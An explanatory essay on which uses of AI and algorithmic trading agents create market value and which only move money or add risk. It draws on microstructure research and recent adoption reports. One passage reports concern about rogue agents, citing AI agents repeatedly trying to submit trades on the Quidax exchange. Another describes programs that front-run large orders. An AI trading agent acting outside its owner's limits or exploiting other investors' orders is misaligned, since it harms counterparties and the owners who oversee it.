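# Which uses of AI agents in markets create value, and which only move money or add risk

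## How can trading create value if one trader's profit is another's loss?

In financial markets, people and firms trade shares, bonds, currencies and contracts, today mostly electronically. Computer programs have placed orders in these markets for decades. More recently, developers have built AI agents, programs that decide what to buy, sell or offer within limits set by their owners. Some of these agents make money, but their profit alone does not show whether anyone else is better off. An agent can profit by making trade cheaper for others or by bringing information into prices. It can also profit by taking money that someone else would have kept, and it may make the market more likely to break down.

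Economists judge whether an activity creates value by comparing the total gain of everyone in the market with what it would have been without the activity. If a share rises after a trade, the rise does not by itself add to that total, because the buyer gains exactly what the seller missed.

### What adds up to zero

In 1991 the economist William Sharpe, in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, gave this thought a precise form. He divided investors into two groups. A passive investor holds every security in proportion to its size, so that a company worth 3 per cent of the market takes up 3 per cent of the portfolio. Everyone else is active. The return on the whole market is then a weighted average,

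R(market) = w × R(passive) + (1 − w) × R(active),

where w is the passive investors' share of the money. Passive investors earn the market return by construction, so active investors must earn it too, on average and before costs. Suppose the market returns 8 per cent and passive investors hold 40 per cent of it. The other 60 per cent also returns 8 per cent, and an active fund that made 10 did so at the expense of active investors who made less. Active investing costs more, because analysts and brokers have to eat. If it costs 1 per cent a year against 0.1 for passive investing, the average active dollar ends with 7 per cent and the passive one with 7.9.

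Larry Harris (2015) makes the same point in *Trading and Electronic Markets*, where he describes trading as a zero-sum game when traders measure their gains against the market index, and a negative-sum game once they pay their costs. A transfer is a gain to one party that comes with an equal loss to another. An activity is zero-sum if all the private profit from it comes from transfers, and it becomes negative-sum once we count the resources people spend on it.

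Sharpe's equality holds for a fixed set of securities, but *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (Pedersen, 2018) objects that the set keeps changing. Companies issue shares and buy them back, and stocks enter and leave the indexes, so even passive investors have to trade, sometimes at worse prices than active ones. For example, when a stock joins an index, index funds all buy at about the same time and push the price up, and investors who bought earlier sell to them. Pedersen discloses that he is a principal at AQR, a firm that manages money actively, but his correction is sound, and Sharpe had partly conceded it in a footnote. However, it changes only who can profit at whose expense. The index fund's extra payment is still the early buyer's profit, so any value trading creates must come from something other than these transfers.

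### Why people who lose money keep trading

Traders' gains and losses cancel out when measured in money against an index, but many people trade for other reasons. Harris calls them utilitarian traders. They include savers moving money into the future, borrowers moving it the other way, companies that need foreign currency to pay a bill, and gamblers who enjoy the risk. If a couple sell their shares to buy a house and the shares rise 5 per cent the next month, they have lost against the index, but they have the house, which they wanted more than the shares. Harris argues that professional traders' profits ultimately come from such people's willingness to pay to use the market.

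Gains from trade are the total benefit created when a good or asset passes to someone who values it more than its present holder does. Transferring risk can create the same kind of benefit. A wheat farmer who fears a fall in prices can sell a futures contract, an agreement to deliver later at a price fixed now, to someone for whom wheat is a small part of a large portfolio. One of them will lose money on the contract, but both had reason to sign it because the price risk mattered more to the farmer than to the buyer.

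Trading can also create value by letting people buy or sell without waiting for someone to take the other side. Buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same time, and *Liquidity and Market Structure* (Grossman and Miller, 1988) models this problem with three dates. On the first date, a customer needs to sell but the eventual buyers have not arrived. The customer can wait until the second date and risk a price change, or sell at once to a market maker (also called a dealer), who continually offers to buy and sell. The market maker pays a little less than the customer could expect to get by waiting, then sells to the buyers when they arrive. The third date only determines the asset's final value.

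In this model, the market makers take on the risk, and the gain comes from splitting it among them. For the traders Grossman and Miller assume, the burden of a risky holding grows with the square of its size, so ten market makers who each take a tenth of the order together bear a tenth of the burden a single holder would. Each also pays a fixed cost for being present, and new ones enter until their earnings just cover it. The model fits the contrast between futures and housing markets rather well. People hedging in futures need to trade within seconds and find crowds of market makers, while someone selling a house cares more about reaching every possible buyer and normally deals with a broker who never owns the house.

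The price of this service is the spread, the gap between the best price at which one can buy and the best price at which one can sell. Liquidity is a broader notion that covers how cheaply, quickly and in what quantity one can trade without moving the price. Market makers lose money when they trade with someone who knows more or reacts sooner, a problem economists call adverse selection. Harris gives the example of crude oil. When the price of the Brent contract changes on one exchange, the West Texas contract on another usually follows, and fast traders trade at the old prices of dealers who have not yet adjusted. These losses are tiny but frequent, and dealers recover them by widening the spread for everybody.

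Finally, prices guide decisions outside the market. An asset's fundamental value is what it is worth given the payments it will yield, which can differ from its current price. An informed speculator has a signal about that value and trades to profit from it, buying what looks cheap. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, an effect called price impact. The speculator's information therefore enters the price, a process called price discovery. The speculator needs someone to trade with, often a noise trader, whose orders have nothing to do with fundamental value, for instance because the trader needs cash.

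To show what would happen if nobody did this work, Pedersen imagines a market in which every investor is passive and asks for the same fraction of each new share issue, whatever its price. Almost anyone could then take a company public, and money would flow to bad ventures. Once enough of them failed, investors would leave, and good companies could no longer raise capital either. This extreme scenario shows that a market needs some informed trading, but not that more is always better. For example, a trader who learns news a second before everyone else may earn a great deal without changing what any company builds.

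### One trade, with and without a faster trader

Suppose a seller values an asset at 95 and a buyer values it at 105. If the buyer gets the asset, the gains from trade total 10, whatever the price. If they trade through a dealer who buys at 99 and sells at 101, the seller gains 4, the buyer gains 4 and the dealer keeps 2.

A trader with a faster connection now enters the market. The dealer is still offering to sell at 100 but is about to raise the price to 101. The faster trader buys at 100 before the dealer can change the offer, then sells to the buyer at 101. This is latency arbitrage, which means profiting from an out-of-date price before the trader who quoted it can withdraw it. The equipment needed to do this costs 0.8.

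| | Dealer alone | With the faster trader |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | 4 | 4 |
| Buyer | 4 | 4 |
| Dealer | 2 | 1 |
| Faster trader | – | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Total | 10 | 9.2 |

The faster trader has made a profit, but the total has fallen by 0.8. The asset reached the same buyer at the same price as before, and the 1 that changed hands is only a transfer.

Economists would call the faster trader's gain of 1 a rent, meaning income above what is needed to bring about a useful service, earned from position, speed, private knowledge or weak competition. Dealers can earn rent too. If 0.5 would have been enough to bring this dealer to the market, the other 1.5 of the original 2 was rent. Rent by itself only moves money, but what people spend to win it and the trades that fail because of it are waste.

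Such failures are easy to produce. If the dealer responds to its losses by buying at 98.5 and selling at 101.5, the original pair still trade. But a second pair, a seller who would accept 98.8 and a buyer who would pay 101.2, would have traded at the old prices and now do not, so another 2.4 of value is lost.

The same equipment can also raise the total if the newcomer uses it to compete openly with the dealer, buying at 99.5 and selling at 100.5. The first pair still trade, now at better prices. Another pair, with values of 99.3 and 100.7, could not trade through the dealer at 99 and 101 but now can, which adds 1.4. If the 0.8 covers both trades, the total is 10.6 instead of 10. The newcomer makes money in both versions, so you can't tell from its profit which one happened.

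The comparison also depends on what would have happened without the dealer. If the first seller and buyer would never have found each other, the dealer creates the full 10 of value, though the dealer keeps only 2. If they would have traded with each other a minute later at 100, the dealer has only saved them a minute of waiting and risk, which may be worth very little.

A table like this leaves out losses that arise from many trades together. Competing dealers may engage in tacit collusion, raising their joint profits by all keeping spreads wide without any agreement or communication. Programs that work well on ordinary days may also contribute to a flash crash, in which prices fall or rise very sharply and mostly reverse within minutes.

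### Three kinds of trading agent, and who uses them

The oldest trading agents are fixed-rule algorithms, which carry out a strategy their designers wrote in advance, such as selling an order in small pieces over an hour, or buying at one price and selling at another whenever the two differ by more than the cost of trading. They have long traded large amounts of real money. Harris (2015) described price gaps that electronic traders closed within a few milliseconds.

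A reinforcement-learning trader finds its own trading rule by trial, error and reward. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form, in which the program searches for the rule that maximises the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The reward is often the return divided by its volatility, so the program learns to hold less when prices swing widely. Because the designer chooses the reward rather than the behaviour, the resulting rule may surprise the program's owner. How much real money such programs handle is uncertain, since trading firms guard their methods. Liz Martin, head of Coinbase Institutional, told Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*, that algorithmic traders "have been using machine learning forever", but machine learning includes much more than reinforcement learning.

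A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that has tools and the authority to act, for example by placing orders or bargaining. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes four parts of such an agent: one takes in news and prices, one stores past experience, one reasons about what to do, and one turns the decision into orders. The paper reviews 185 studies up to the end of September 2026. In 80 of them, researchers tested a system that issued its own trades, on past prices, in simulation or live. Only 47 of the 80 reported explicit trading costs. For the other 33, readers cannot tell whether the agent would still have made a profit after trading costs, and Sharpe's arithmetic is a reason to doubt it.

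Small investors have taken up language-model agents fastest. The American brokerage Robinhood (2026) let customers connect their own agents in May, and by 29 September more than 150,000 had opened accounts for them. Agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, though this is not a count of trades. The company then announced that agents built into its app would soon be available to eligible US customers. These agents can use only the money in a separate account, and customers approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect their own agents (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Ang reports that the crypto exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit have introduced similar features. Alex Svanevik, head of the analytics firm Nansen, told Ang that he expects trading through agents to be the norm by 2028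 but that the turning point has not yet come.

Professional firms are more cautious. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reported in late November 2026 that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production, but that is far from letting it trade unsupervised. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise skepticism about banks' adoption claims because the industry has no clear definition of adoption and no good way to measure the return on it. Human traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep them in work for a while. Their forecast deserves some skepticism because they are judging their own replacement. The worry about rogue agents is harder to dismiss, since Ang reports that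 the research lab Transluce found that AI agents repeatedly tried and failed to submit trades on the crypto exchange Quidax on 19 and 20 September.

Knowing which of these three labels fits an agent is not enough to tell whether it is useful. Harris observes that many traders who engage in arbitrage also act as dealers, and Grossman and Miller note that the same firm can demand immediacy at one time and supply it at another. A single program can do three different things within a minute. It buys shares from a pension fund that needs cash now and holds them until a buyer appears, which is a service. Seconds later it trades against another dealer's out-of-date quote. Then it infers from the public data feed that someone is buying a large block in small pieces, and it buys before the rest of the order is filled, which raises that person's costs. Harris classes this last trade as parasitic, notes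 that some traders already use AI to find such orders, and adds that it is legal if they obtained the information properly. The program's profit for the day combines all three activities, so judging what it did for the market means looking at each one separately.

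## How can one tell whether a particular trader adds anything?

A trader's daily profit combines the results of different activities. Researchers start to separate them by looking at how the price moved after each trade.

### What the price does after a trade

They compare each trade with the midpoint, the price halfway between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. The midpoint is a rough estimate of what the asset is worth at that moment. Let p be the price of the trade, m the midpoint when it happens, and m′ the midpoint some time later. For a trade that a buyer started,

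effective half-spread = p − m

price impact = m′ − m

realised half-spread = p − m′

For a trade that a seller started, the signs reverse. The effective half-spread is what the buyer paid for trading at once. Price impact is how far the midpoint then moved in the buyer's direction. The realised half-spread is what remains for the liquidity provider, the trader whose standing offer the buyer accepted. Adding the last two cancels m′, so their sum always equals the effective half-spread.

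Suppose a buyer pays 100.02 when the midpoint is 100.00, and five minutes later the midpoint is 100.05. The effective half-spread is 2 cents and the price impact is 5 cents, so the realised half-spread is minus 3 cents. The market maker charged 2 cents for the service, but the asset it sold is now worth 3 cents more than the buyer paid. If the midpoint had stayed at 100.00, there would have been no price impact and the market maker would have kept the 2 cents.

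This calculation can't distinguish between three possible explanations for the 5 cents of price impact. The buyer may have worked out something about the company that nobody else knew. The news may have already moved the price on another exchange, in which case the midpoint would have reached 100.05 a second later anyway. Or the buying itself may have pushed the price up, in which case it should drift back.

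*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) applied these measures, over a ten-second horizon, to 16 high-frequency trading firms, whose programs trade very often and usually hold positions briefly. It used the Swedish regulator's records of trades in 25 large shares from 2010 to 2014, which identify both sides of every trade. Trades started by the five fastest firms had about 16 per cent more price impact than those started by the slower firms. When the five fastest supplied liquidity, they kept about half a basis point more than the slower firms (a basis point is a hundredth of a per cent). Speed helped them both to trade against other traders' quotes and to protect their own. These results do not show how much of the extra price impact was information that would otherwise have stayed out of the price.

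### The answer depends on the clock

Ten seconds and five minutes are both arbitrary intervals. Conrad and Wahal (2016) point out in *The Term Structure of Liquidity Provision* that theory gives no guidance on the right one. If the interval is too short, the price may still be moving because the same investor is buying more. If it is too long, unrelated news outweighs the effect of the trade. For years most researchers used five minutes, and at the time of the paper the US Securities and Exchange Commission required exchanges to use it in their reports on execution quality.

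Conrad and Wahal instead measured realised half-spreads at many intervals for nearly all US shares from 2000 to 2015. One second after a trade, liquidity providers' gains were about 17 basis points of the value traded in 2000 but only 0.16 in 2012. Beyond one second, the 2012 figure was negative, so two researchers using the same trades could disagree about whether supplying liquidity made money that year, depending on the interval they chose. In large shares, the average provider's gain disappeared after about a minute and a half in 2000 but within seconds by 2015. The article that grew out of this draft, Conrad and Wahal (2020), found that most of a trade's price impact arrives within 15 seconds in large shares and 60 seconds in small ones. The conventional five-minute interval is therefore too long for most purposes now, and a result that holds at only one interval is weak evidence.

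### Who paid

Another approach is to trace which traders make money and from whom. It works best in futures, where one side's gain in money is the other side's loss. *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012), an early version of the Swedish project, used records from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator. These identify the accounts on both sides of each trade in the E-mini, a contract on the S&P 500 share index then worth about $50,000.

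Researchers classified accounts by behaviour. A high-frequency trader had to trade more than 5,000 contracts on a typical day, hold few contracts during the day, and end it with almost none. In August 2010, 65 firms met the test and accounted for 54 per cent of trading. The 14 "aggressive" firms started at least 60 per cent of their trades, while "passive" firms started fewer than 20 per cent and mostly waited for others to accept their offers. "Mixed" firms fell between the two.

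To find out which groups made money from which others, the researchers took two groups at a time and kept only the trades between them. They valued each side's position at intervals of a minute or less, reset the holdings to zero each time, and added up the gains. The results for the aggressive firms are below.

| Trading partner | Share of aggressive firms' profit | Partner's loss per contract |
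|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized and hard-to-classify traders | 37.2% | $2.49 |
| Mixed high-frequency firms | 32.8% | $2.02 |
| Passive high-frequency firms | 11.6% | $1.93 |
| Other market makers | 8.9% | $2.64 |
| Large investors who hold overnight | 7.7% | $1.92 |
| Small traders | 1.7% | $3.49 |

About 44 per cent of the profit came from other high-frequency firms. Small traders lost the most per contract, but they traded so little that their losses were only a very small part of the total.

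The right-hand column should not be read as a measure of harm. Small traders lost $4.25 per contract to ordinary market makers and $5.05 to passive high-frequency firms, both more than they lost to aggressive high-frequency firms. The smallest possible price step in this contract was $12.50, so $5.05 is less than half a step and looks much like the ordinary price of trading immediately. If the passive firms had left, the small traders would still have had to pay someone, perhaps more. A loss on futures also may not be a loss overall if the investor was hedging, as the wheat farmer was.

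Here too, whether a firm shows a profit or a loss depends on the time interval. Baron and colleagues split profits by how long traders take to earn them. They found that the typical aggressive firm lost money on swings lasting 11 to 1,000 market trades and made money on swings of 1,001 to 100,000, while passive firms did the reverse. At roughly ten trades a second, 1,000 trades take a little under two minutes. Passive firms seem to earn the spread first and then lose part of it to better-informed traders, who need time to earn back the spread they paid.

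Using Swedish data, Baron and colleagues divided the high-frequency firms' total revenue by everyone else's trading volume and got between 0.113 and 0.426 basis points, depending on the month, or 11 to 43 cents on a 10,000-dollar trade. The effective half-spread on the same shares was 2 to 6 basis points, or 2 to 6 dollars on that trade. Gains and losses among the 16 firms cancel out in total revenue, so the revenue figure is a fair measure of what the group took from outsiders. It does not include what the outsiders got in return, or what they might have paid without the firms.

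### How much information prices contain

Price discovery needs its own measures. In 1995 the economist Joel Hasbrouck proposed one, the information share, for assets that trade in several markets. It measures where new information shows up first. For example, the S&P 500 index trades both as a futures contract and as a fund that holds the shares. The two prices can differ briefly, but arbitrage pulls them together, so a statistical model can treat both as noisy readings of one underlying value. A market's information share is the fraction of the variance in that value's movements that comes from surprises in the market's own price.

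If the underlying value moves by 0.8 of any surprise in the futures price plus 0.2 of any surprise in the fund's price, and the two surprises are uncorrelated and equally large on average, the variance is proportional to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The futures contribute 0.64 of that, so their information share is 0.64/0.68, or 94 per cent. In practice the surprises are often correlated, and researchers can then give only upper and lower limits for the share. Hasbrouck later found that the E-mini contributed more than any other market to price discovery in the index, which is partly why Baron and colleagues chose to study it.

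The shares always add up to 100 per cent, however much information there is to divide. A market that regularly moves a few milliseconds ahead of the others gets most of the total, even if the information would have reached every price within the second. The measure can therefore help identify which market leads, but it is nearly useless for judging whether that lead matters.

*Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?* (Bai, Philippon and Savov, 2013) tests prices over a much longer period. If prices contain information about companies, companies with high prices today should earn more in later years. For each year, the paper compares large US companies' market value, relative to their assets, with their earnings one, three and five years later. It controls for current earnings and industry, because predicting that a profitable company will stay profitable takes no skill. Suppose a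 company valued one standard deviation above average earns, three years later, 4 cents more per dollar of today's assets than a similar company with an average valuation. Price informativeness is then 0.04.

In the revised version of the paper, which covers 1960 to 2014, this number was over 50 per cent higher in 2010 than in 1960 at the three- and five-year horizons, but had hardly changed at one year. The first draft reported no improvement at all. The authors later traced the mistake to three choices of method, including a failure to adjust earnings for inflation, which made prices in inflationary years seem better at forecasting than they were. The measure is sensitive enough to method that these choices hid a fifty-year trend. It also covers the whole market over decades, so it cannot be used to attribute any of the improvement to a particular kind of trader.

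A price that forecasts well may not help anyone, either. A company's managers may already know everything their share price predicts, because investors learned it from them. Bai and colleagues therefore separate how well prices forecast from how much they reveal to managers, defined as how much better managers can predict their company's prospects when they see the share price. Nobody can observe what managers know, so the researchers inferred this from how much companies invested and how well that investment paid.

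### What would have happened without the trader

To tell what a trader adds, one would have to run the market twice, with and without the trader, and compare the results. Nobody can do that, so researchers look for situations that approximate this comparison.

Comparing days when the trader is active with days when it isn't will usually mislead, because traders choose when to trade. If a market maker stays away on volatile days, spreads will be narrower when it is active even if it does nothing to narrow them. The survivors in the futures data are also not a fair sample of the firms that tried, because new aggressive firms were more likely than established ones to quit.

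Comparing the weeks before and after a change isn't much safer. Conrad and Wahal found that the cost of trading US financial shares rose by 4.89 basis points around the 2008 ban on short selling (selling borrowed shares to bet on a fall in price). But regulators imposed the ban days after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, when trading costs would have risen anyway.

Researchers need a natural experiment, an event outside their control that brings in or removes a trader for reasons unrelated to the state of the market and leaves a similar group of shares unaffected. Suppose a new trader enters one set of shares, and their average spread falls over the next month from 3.0 to 2.4 basis points. In similar shares that the trader ignored, the spread falls from 3.1 to 2.8. Spreads fell by 0.3 basis points without the trader, so it can be credited with only the other 0.3 of the 0.6 drop. Even this assumes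 that the trader didn't leave the second set to enter the first, which would exaggerate its effect. One well-known natural experiment is the New York Stock Exchange's phased switch to automated quotes over several months in 2003.

The Stockholm exchange created a natural experiment when it offered traders faster connections in March 2011 and September 2012. Baron and colleagues found that high-frequency firms that moved up the speed ranking as a result increased their revenue and risk-adjusted returns relative to those that moved down. Only seven firms changed rank, and they call the evidence suggestive. The design is good, but it measures the effect of speed on the fast firms themselves. To learn whether those firms added anything, one would need the trading costs of the pension funds that traded with them in the same weeks.

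For AI, the best experiment so far comes from ChatGPT outages, whose timing does not depend on the stock market. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) compared US share trading during outages with trading at other times. Volume fell during outages, and it fell more for companies that had released news just before or during them, when investors would have had something for the chatbot to read. According to Singapore Management University, the drop was roughly 10 per cent of average volume, and the team checked news reports to make sure other services had not failed at the same times. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) looked only at small investors and found that volume fell by 5.6 per cent and the number of trades by 6.3 per cent.

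Price impact and the variance of returns also fell during the outages. Cheng and colleagues read this as a sign of less informed trading, which suggests that people who use ChatGPT do bring information into prices. But lower price impact also means that other people's trades moved the price less against them while the chatbot was down. The finding is therefore evidence that AI-assisted traders both add information and raise other traders' costs, and the net effect depends on whether the information was worth those costs. Cheng and colleagues also report that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. A short outage cannot show this directly, so the claim rests on more assumptions than the finding that volume fell.

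An outage also differs from a permanent loss, because investors may wait out an afternoon without a tool but would replace one that was gone for good. And it takes the tool away from everyone at once, so we can learn little from it about a single agent. If one of five identical arbitrage programs disappeared, the other four would probably make its trades within the same second, with no noticeable effect on the market.

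### What the numbers leave out

None of these methods directly measures the gains from trade, since nobody records how much a buyer would have been willing to pay. Most studies use the spread instead, which can be a poor substitute because much of the saving from a narrower spread may be a transfer from dealers. Suppose the spread on a share falls from 4 cents to 2. On the 1,000 shares that would have changed hands anyway, buyers and sellers together save 20 dollars, which the dealers lose. The new value comes from pairs of traders whose valuations were between 2 and 4 cents apart, who could not trade before. If they trade 100 shares and their valuations differ by 3 cents on average, the total gain is 3 dollars, before anyone's costs.

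A narrow spread may also be available only for small orders. An investor who buys in 100 slices might pay a half-spread of 1 cent on each, but if every slice pushes the price up by a tenth of a cent, the average slice costs about 6 cents more than the starting midpoint. Conrad and Wahal raise this problem when discussing the fall in US effective half-spreads, which by 2015 were almost a twelfth of their level in 2000. They could not see investors' full orders, so they looked at ten-minute periods when most trades went in one direction. Trading in those periods cost less in 2015 than in 2010, so large investors seem to have shared in the improvement, at least over those years.

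The resources that traders use up are harder to measure. For the futures market, Baron and colleagues knew that firms paid the exchange 15 cents per contract, but not what they spent on computers and staff, so they reported profits before most costs. Company accounts give some of this information. According to the Swedish study, fixed costs such as data and technology at three large high-frequency firms in 2014 were 17.7 per cent of trading revenue at Virtu, 22.7 per cent at KCG and 27.2 per cent at Flow Traders. The accounts do not separate what a firm spent on serving customers from what it spent on being faster than its rivals, and only the second is waste. Exchange message data help separate the two because they include orders that arrived too late to trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used these data in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* to study races between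 fast traders.

The greatest obstacle with AI agents is more basic, because outsiders cannot tell which accounts they run. Baron and colleagues noted in 2012 that no public dataset identified even high-frequency traders. Regulators' records identify the account or the firm but not how it makes decisions. Researchers have identified high-frequency traders by their behaviour or, in Sweden, by how the firms described themselves, and the two methods gave almost the same list. Neither method would identify a language-model agent that buys a few shares a week for a schoolteacher. The futures study's rules would class it among the 21,761 small traders. Brokers could do better. Robinhood, for example, could compare what the agents' separate accounts pay and earn with the results of customers who trade for themselves.

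## When does better information make prices more useful?

A trader who learns something before everyone else can usually profit from it, even if the knowledge helps nobody else. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, explained this by separating foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge means knowing early what everyone will eventually find out, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery means finding something that would stay hidden if nobody looked for it, such as whether a useful new alloy is possible.

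### Knowing early and finding out

Hirshleifer imagined a community of identical people who own nothing but corn. Each has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if the harvest is good, or 80 if it is bad. Everyone puts the chance of a good harvest at 60 per cent. They can trade two kinds of claim, one that pays a unit of corn next year only if the harvest is good and one that pays only if it is bad. Given the preferences Hirshleifer assumes, a good-harvest claim costs 0.3 units of today's corn. A bad-harvest claim costs more, at 0.5 units, because corn is worth more to people when they have little of it.

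Suppose one person secretly learns that the harvest will be good. They can sell their 80 bad-harvest claims, which they know will be worthless, for 40 units and use those to buy 133 good-harvest claims. Next year they will have 333 units instead of 200, and the extra 133 will come out of their neighbours' share. If everyone had learned the news at once, the price of a good-harvest claim would have risen to 0.5, nobody would have traded, and each person would still have had 100 units now and 200 next year. The news doesn't make the community as a whole better off, so anything people spend on getting it first is wasted.

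Public news can even do harm if it comes before people have insured themselves. Once everyone knows that wheat prices will fall, a farmer can't avoid the loss by selling a futures contract. Hirshleifer shows that cautious people would pay to delay such news until they had traded.

The result changes when people can respond to the news by changing what they produce. In Hirshleifer's next example, each person can give up one unit of corn today to grow 2.5 more next year, using a crop that yields only in a good year or one that yields only in a bad year. At the original prices the bad-year crop is worth 1.25 units and the good-year crop 0.75, so everyone plants the bad-year crop. Even someone who secretly knows the year will be good does this, because they can sell the claims on that crop today for 1.25. Once the news is public, everyone plants the good-year crop instead and has 2.5 more units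 to eat. A speculator who has already bought good-harvest claims gains by spreading the news, because the price of those claims then rises. Speculation can therefore help information reach people who can use it.

There is a stronger case that discovery is useful, but the discoverer's trading profit is a poor measure of its value. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, mostly without success, to stop others from copying it. Hirshleifer points out that Whitney could have bet on the prices of cotton and of the land that grew it. Profits from such bets have no fixed relation to an invention's value. For example, a small improvement in locomotives might lead planners to choose a different railway route, which would greatly change land prices along both routes.

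Learning a company's quarterly earnings early is a clear case of foreknowledge, since the company will publish them anyway. Evidence that a lender's customers cannot repay is closer to discovery, because the lender's accounts might not show the losses until after several more years of bad loans. The value of the information depends on whether it reaches someone who can still change a decision.

### Why research has to pay

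If prices already reflected everything research could find, nobody could earn back the cost of doing it. Research would stop, and prices would then reflect none of its findings. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this paradox.

Traders in the model choose whether to pay to learn part of what an asset will be worth. Those who pay buy when the news is good, which raises the price. The others watch the price and infer some of the news from it, but not all, because the price also moves when the supply of the asset changes for unrelated reasons. As more traders pay, the price gives away more of what they know, and the advantage of paying shrinks. The market settles when both groups do equally well after the cost of research. At that point

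informativeness of the price = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n.

Informativeness here is the squared correlation between the price and what the researchers know, so a value of 1 would mean that the price reveals everything they know. In the formula, a is traders' aversion to risk, c is the cost of research, and n is the ratio of the uncertainty that research can remove to the uncertainty that nobody can remove. If n is 1 and a times c is 0.1, informativeness is 0.78. If the cost of research halves, informativeness rises to 0.89.

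This is the main theoretical reason to welcome AI analysis. The amount of unrelated trading does not appear in the formula because more of it hides the researchers' trades better, which attracts more researchers, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. But if research became so cheap that everyone did it, everyone would hold the same view and hardly anyone would trade.

Some trading profit must therefore go to those who do the research. In this model that profit only just covers the cost of the research, so none of it is rent. But the asset pays the same whatever its price, so the research cannot raise output, just as early news could not in Hirshleifer's community before anyone could plant. Grossman and Stiglitz acknowledge that they leave the social benefits of information open.

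### What fast traders add and what they may discourage

High-frequency traders are a good test because much of what they know is very short-term foreknowledge. In *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013) used NASDAQ records from 2008 and 2009 that identify trades by 26 high-frequency firms in 120 US shares. With a statistical model, they split each price movement into a permanent part, which they treat as information, and a temporary part, which they treat as error. When the firms accepted other traders' offers, they tended to trade in the direction of the permanent changes and against the errors. The published version, *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014), reports that this also held on the most volatile days.

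Trading against temporary pricing errors can help outsiders. A pension fund that buys a large block in small pieces temporarily pushes the price up, and a fast trader who sells to it then reduces the fund's costs. However, the fast firms' trades predicted price changes only less than three or four seconds ahead, and were related to public information such as economic announcements and imbalances between standing offers to buy and sell. No company changes its plans within four seconds, so by Hirshleifer's test the gain from faster prices is small. Other investors pay for it through adverse selection, as Brogaard and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that nobody knows how those investors would have behaved without the fast firms.

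In a later talk at Imperial College London, researchers credited high-frequency traders with 60 to 80 per cent of price discovery, mostly through the offers they post rather than those they accept. Like Hasbrouck's information share, this figure does not measure how much information there is in total.

*Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (Weller, 2018) measures how much of a company's scheduled news enters its share price in the month before publication. Suppose a share rises 10 per cent from a month before an earnings announcement until just after it, and 4 points of that rise come at the announcement. Investors had then worked out 60 per cent of the news beforehand. Across 54,879 stock-quarters (one share in one quarter), prices before announcements contained 9 to 13 per cent less information for each additional standard deviation of algorithmic trading. In the example,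 the 60 per cent would fall to between 52 and 55 per cent.

Researchers estimate the amount of algorithmic trading from patterns in market data. *Tick Size Tolls* (2018) lists four patterns used in earlier work: many very small orders, many orders per trade, many cancellations per trade, and a small average trade size.

One explanation for Weller's result is that trading programs copy investors who do research. Suppose a fund spends 40,000 dollars to learn that a share trading at 20 dollars is worth 21. It buys 100,000 shares in small orders at an average of 20.40 and makes 60,000, or 20,000 after paying for the research. Then a program learns to spot the pattern and buys ahead of the fund's remaining orders. The fund now pays 20.70 on average and makes 30,000, which is a loss of 10,000 after paying for the research. Next time the fund doesn't do the research, so the program has nothing to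 copy.

Weller's finding is therefore compatible with that of Brogaard and colleagues. Algorithms can put existing information into prices within seconds and still leave investors with less reason to produce new information. It is harder to say how much this matters. Earnings news comes out within the month anyway, so a delay in pricing it may do little harm. The greater loss would be the research that investors never do on questions that company announcements don't answer.

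### What AI is used to look for

AI makes research cheaper, but traders decide what to research, and the most profitable subject may not be the most useful one. Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, made this argument in May 2026 on a panel transcribed in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). He expects cheaper information to make prices more accurate, lower companies' cost of capital, and help banks and venture capitalists make better funding decisions. But he sees a danger that the added research capacity will go to the wrong kinds of information.

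His first example is market data. Trading firms can use AI to extract signals from the record of orders and prices, but that record is informative only because somebody researched companies and traded on what they found. This is the same copying problem, but AI makes the research easier to copy.

His second is speed. Cheap, fast trading on rough signals brings news into prices sooner, but it lowers the reward for slower, more careful work. Suppose a share priced at 100 is equally likely to be worth 120 or 80, and an analyst can find out which with a week's work. The analyst makes 20 a share either way. Now suppose a program reads the first headline about the company, which points in the right direction 80 per cent of the time, and trades until the price is 112 or 88. The analyst then makes only 8 a share if the headline was right and 32 if it was wrong. The analyst's average profit falls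 from 20 a share to 12.8.

If a week of research costs the equivalent of 15 a share, it was worth doing before but no longer is. The price is then more accurate after a minute than it used to be, but less accurate after a week. If the research costs only 10, the analyst still does it, and the market has both the fast signal and the careful one. So Foucault's argument depends on the cost of careful research falling less than the cost of quick reactions.

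Foucault's third concern is how far ahead new data helps traders forecast. Traders now buy "alternative data", such as records of social media activity, which tends to help forecast earnings for the next quarter or year but not much further. In work with Olivier Dessaint and Laurent Frésard, he found that US share analysts' short-term forecasts had improved over the long run, while their forecasts for two, three and four years ahead had become worse. The three also found a connection between new alternative data about a company and the quality of forecasts for it, which suggests that analysts are moving their effort to where the data is.

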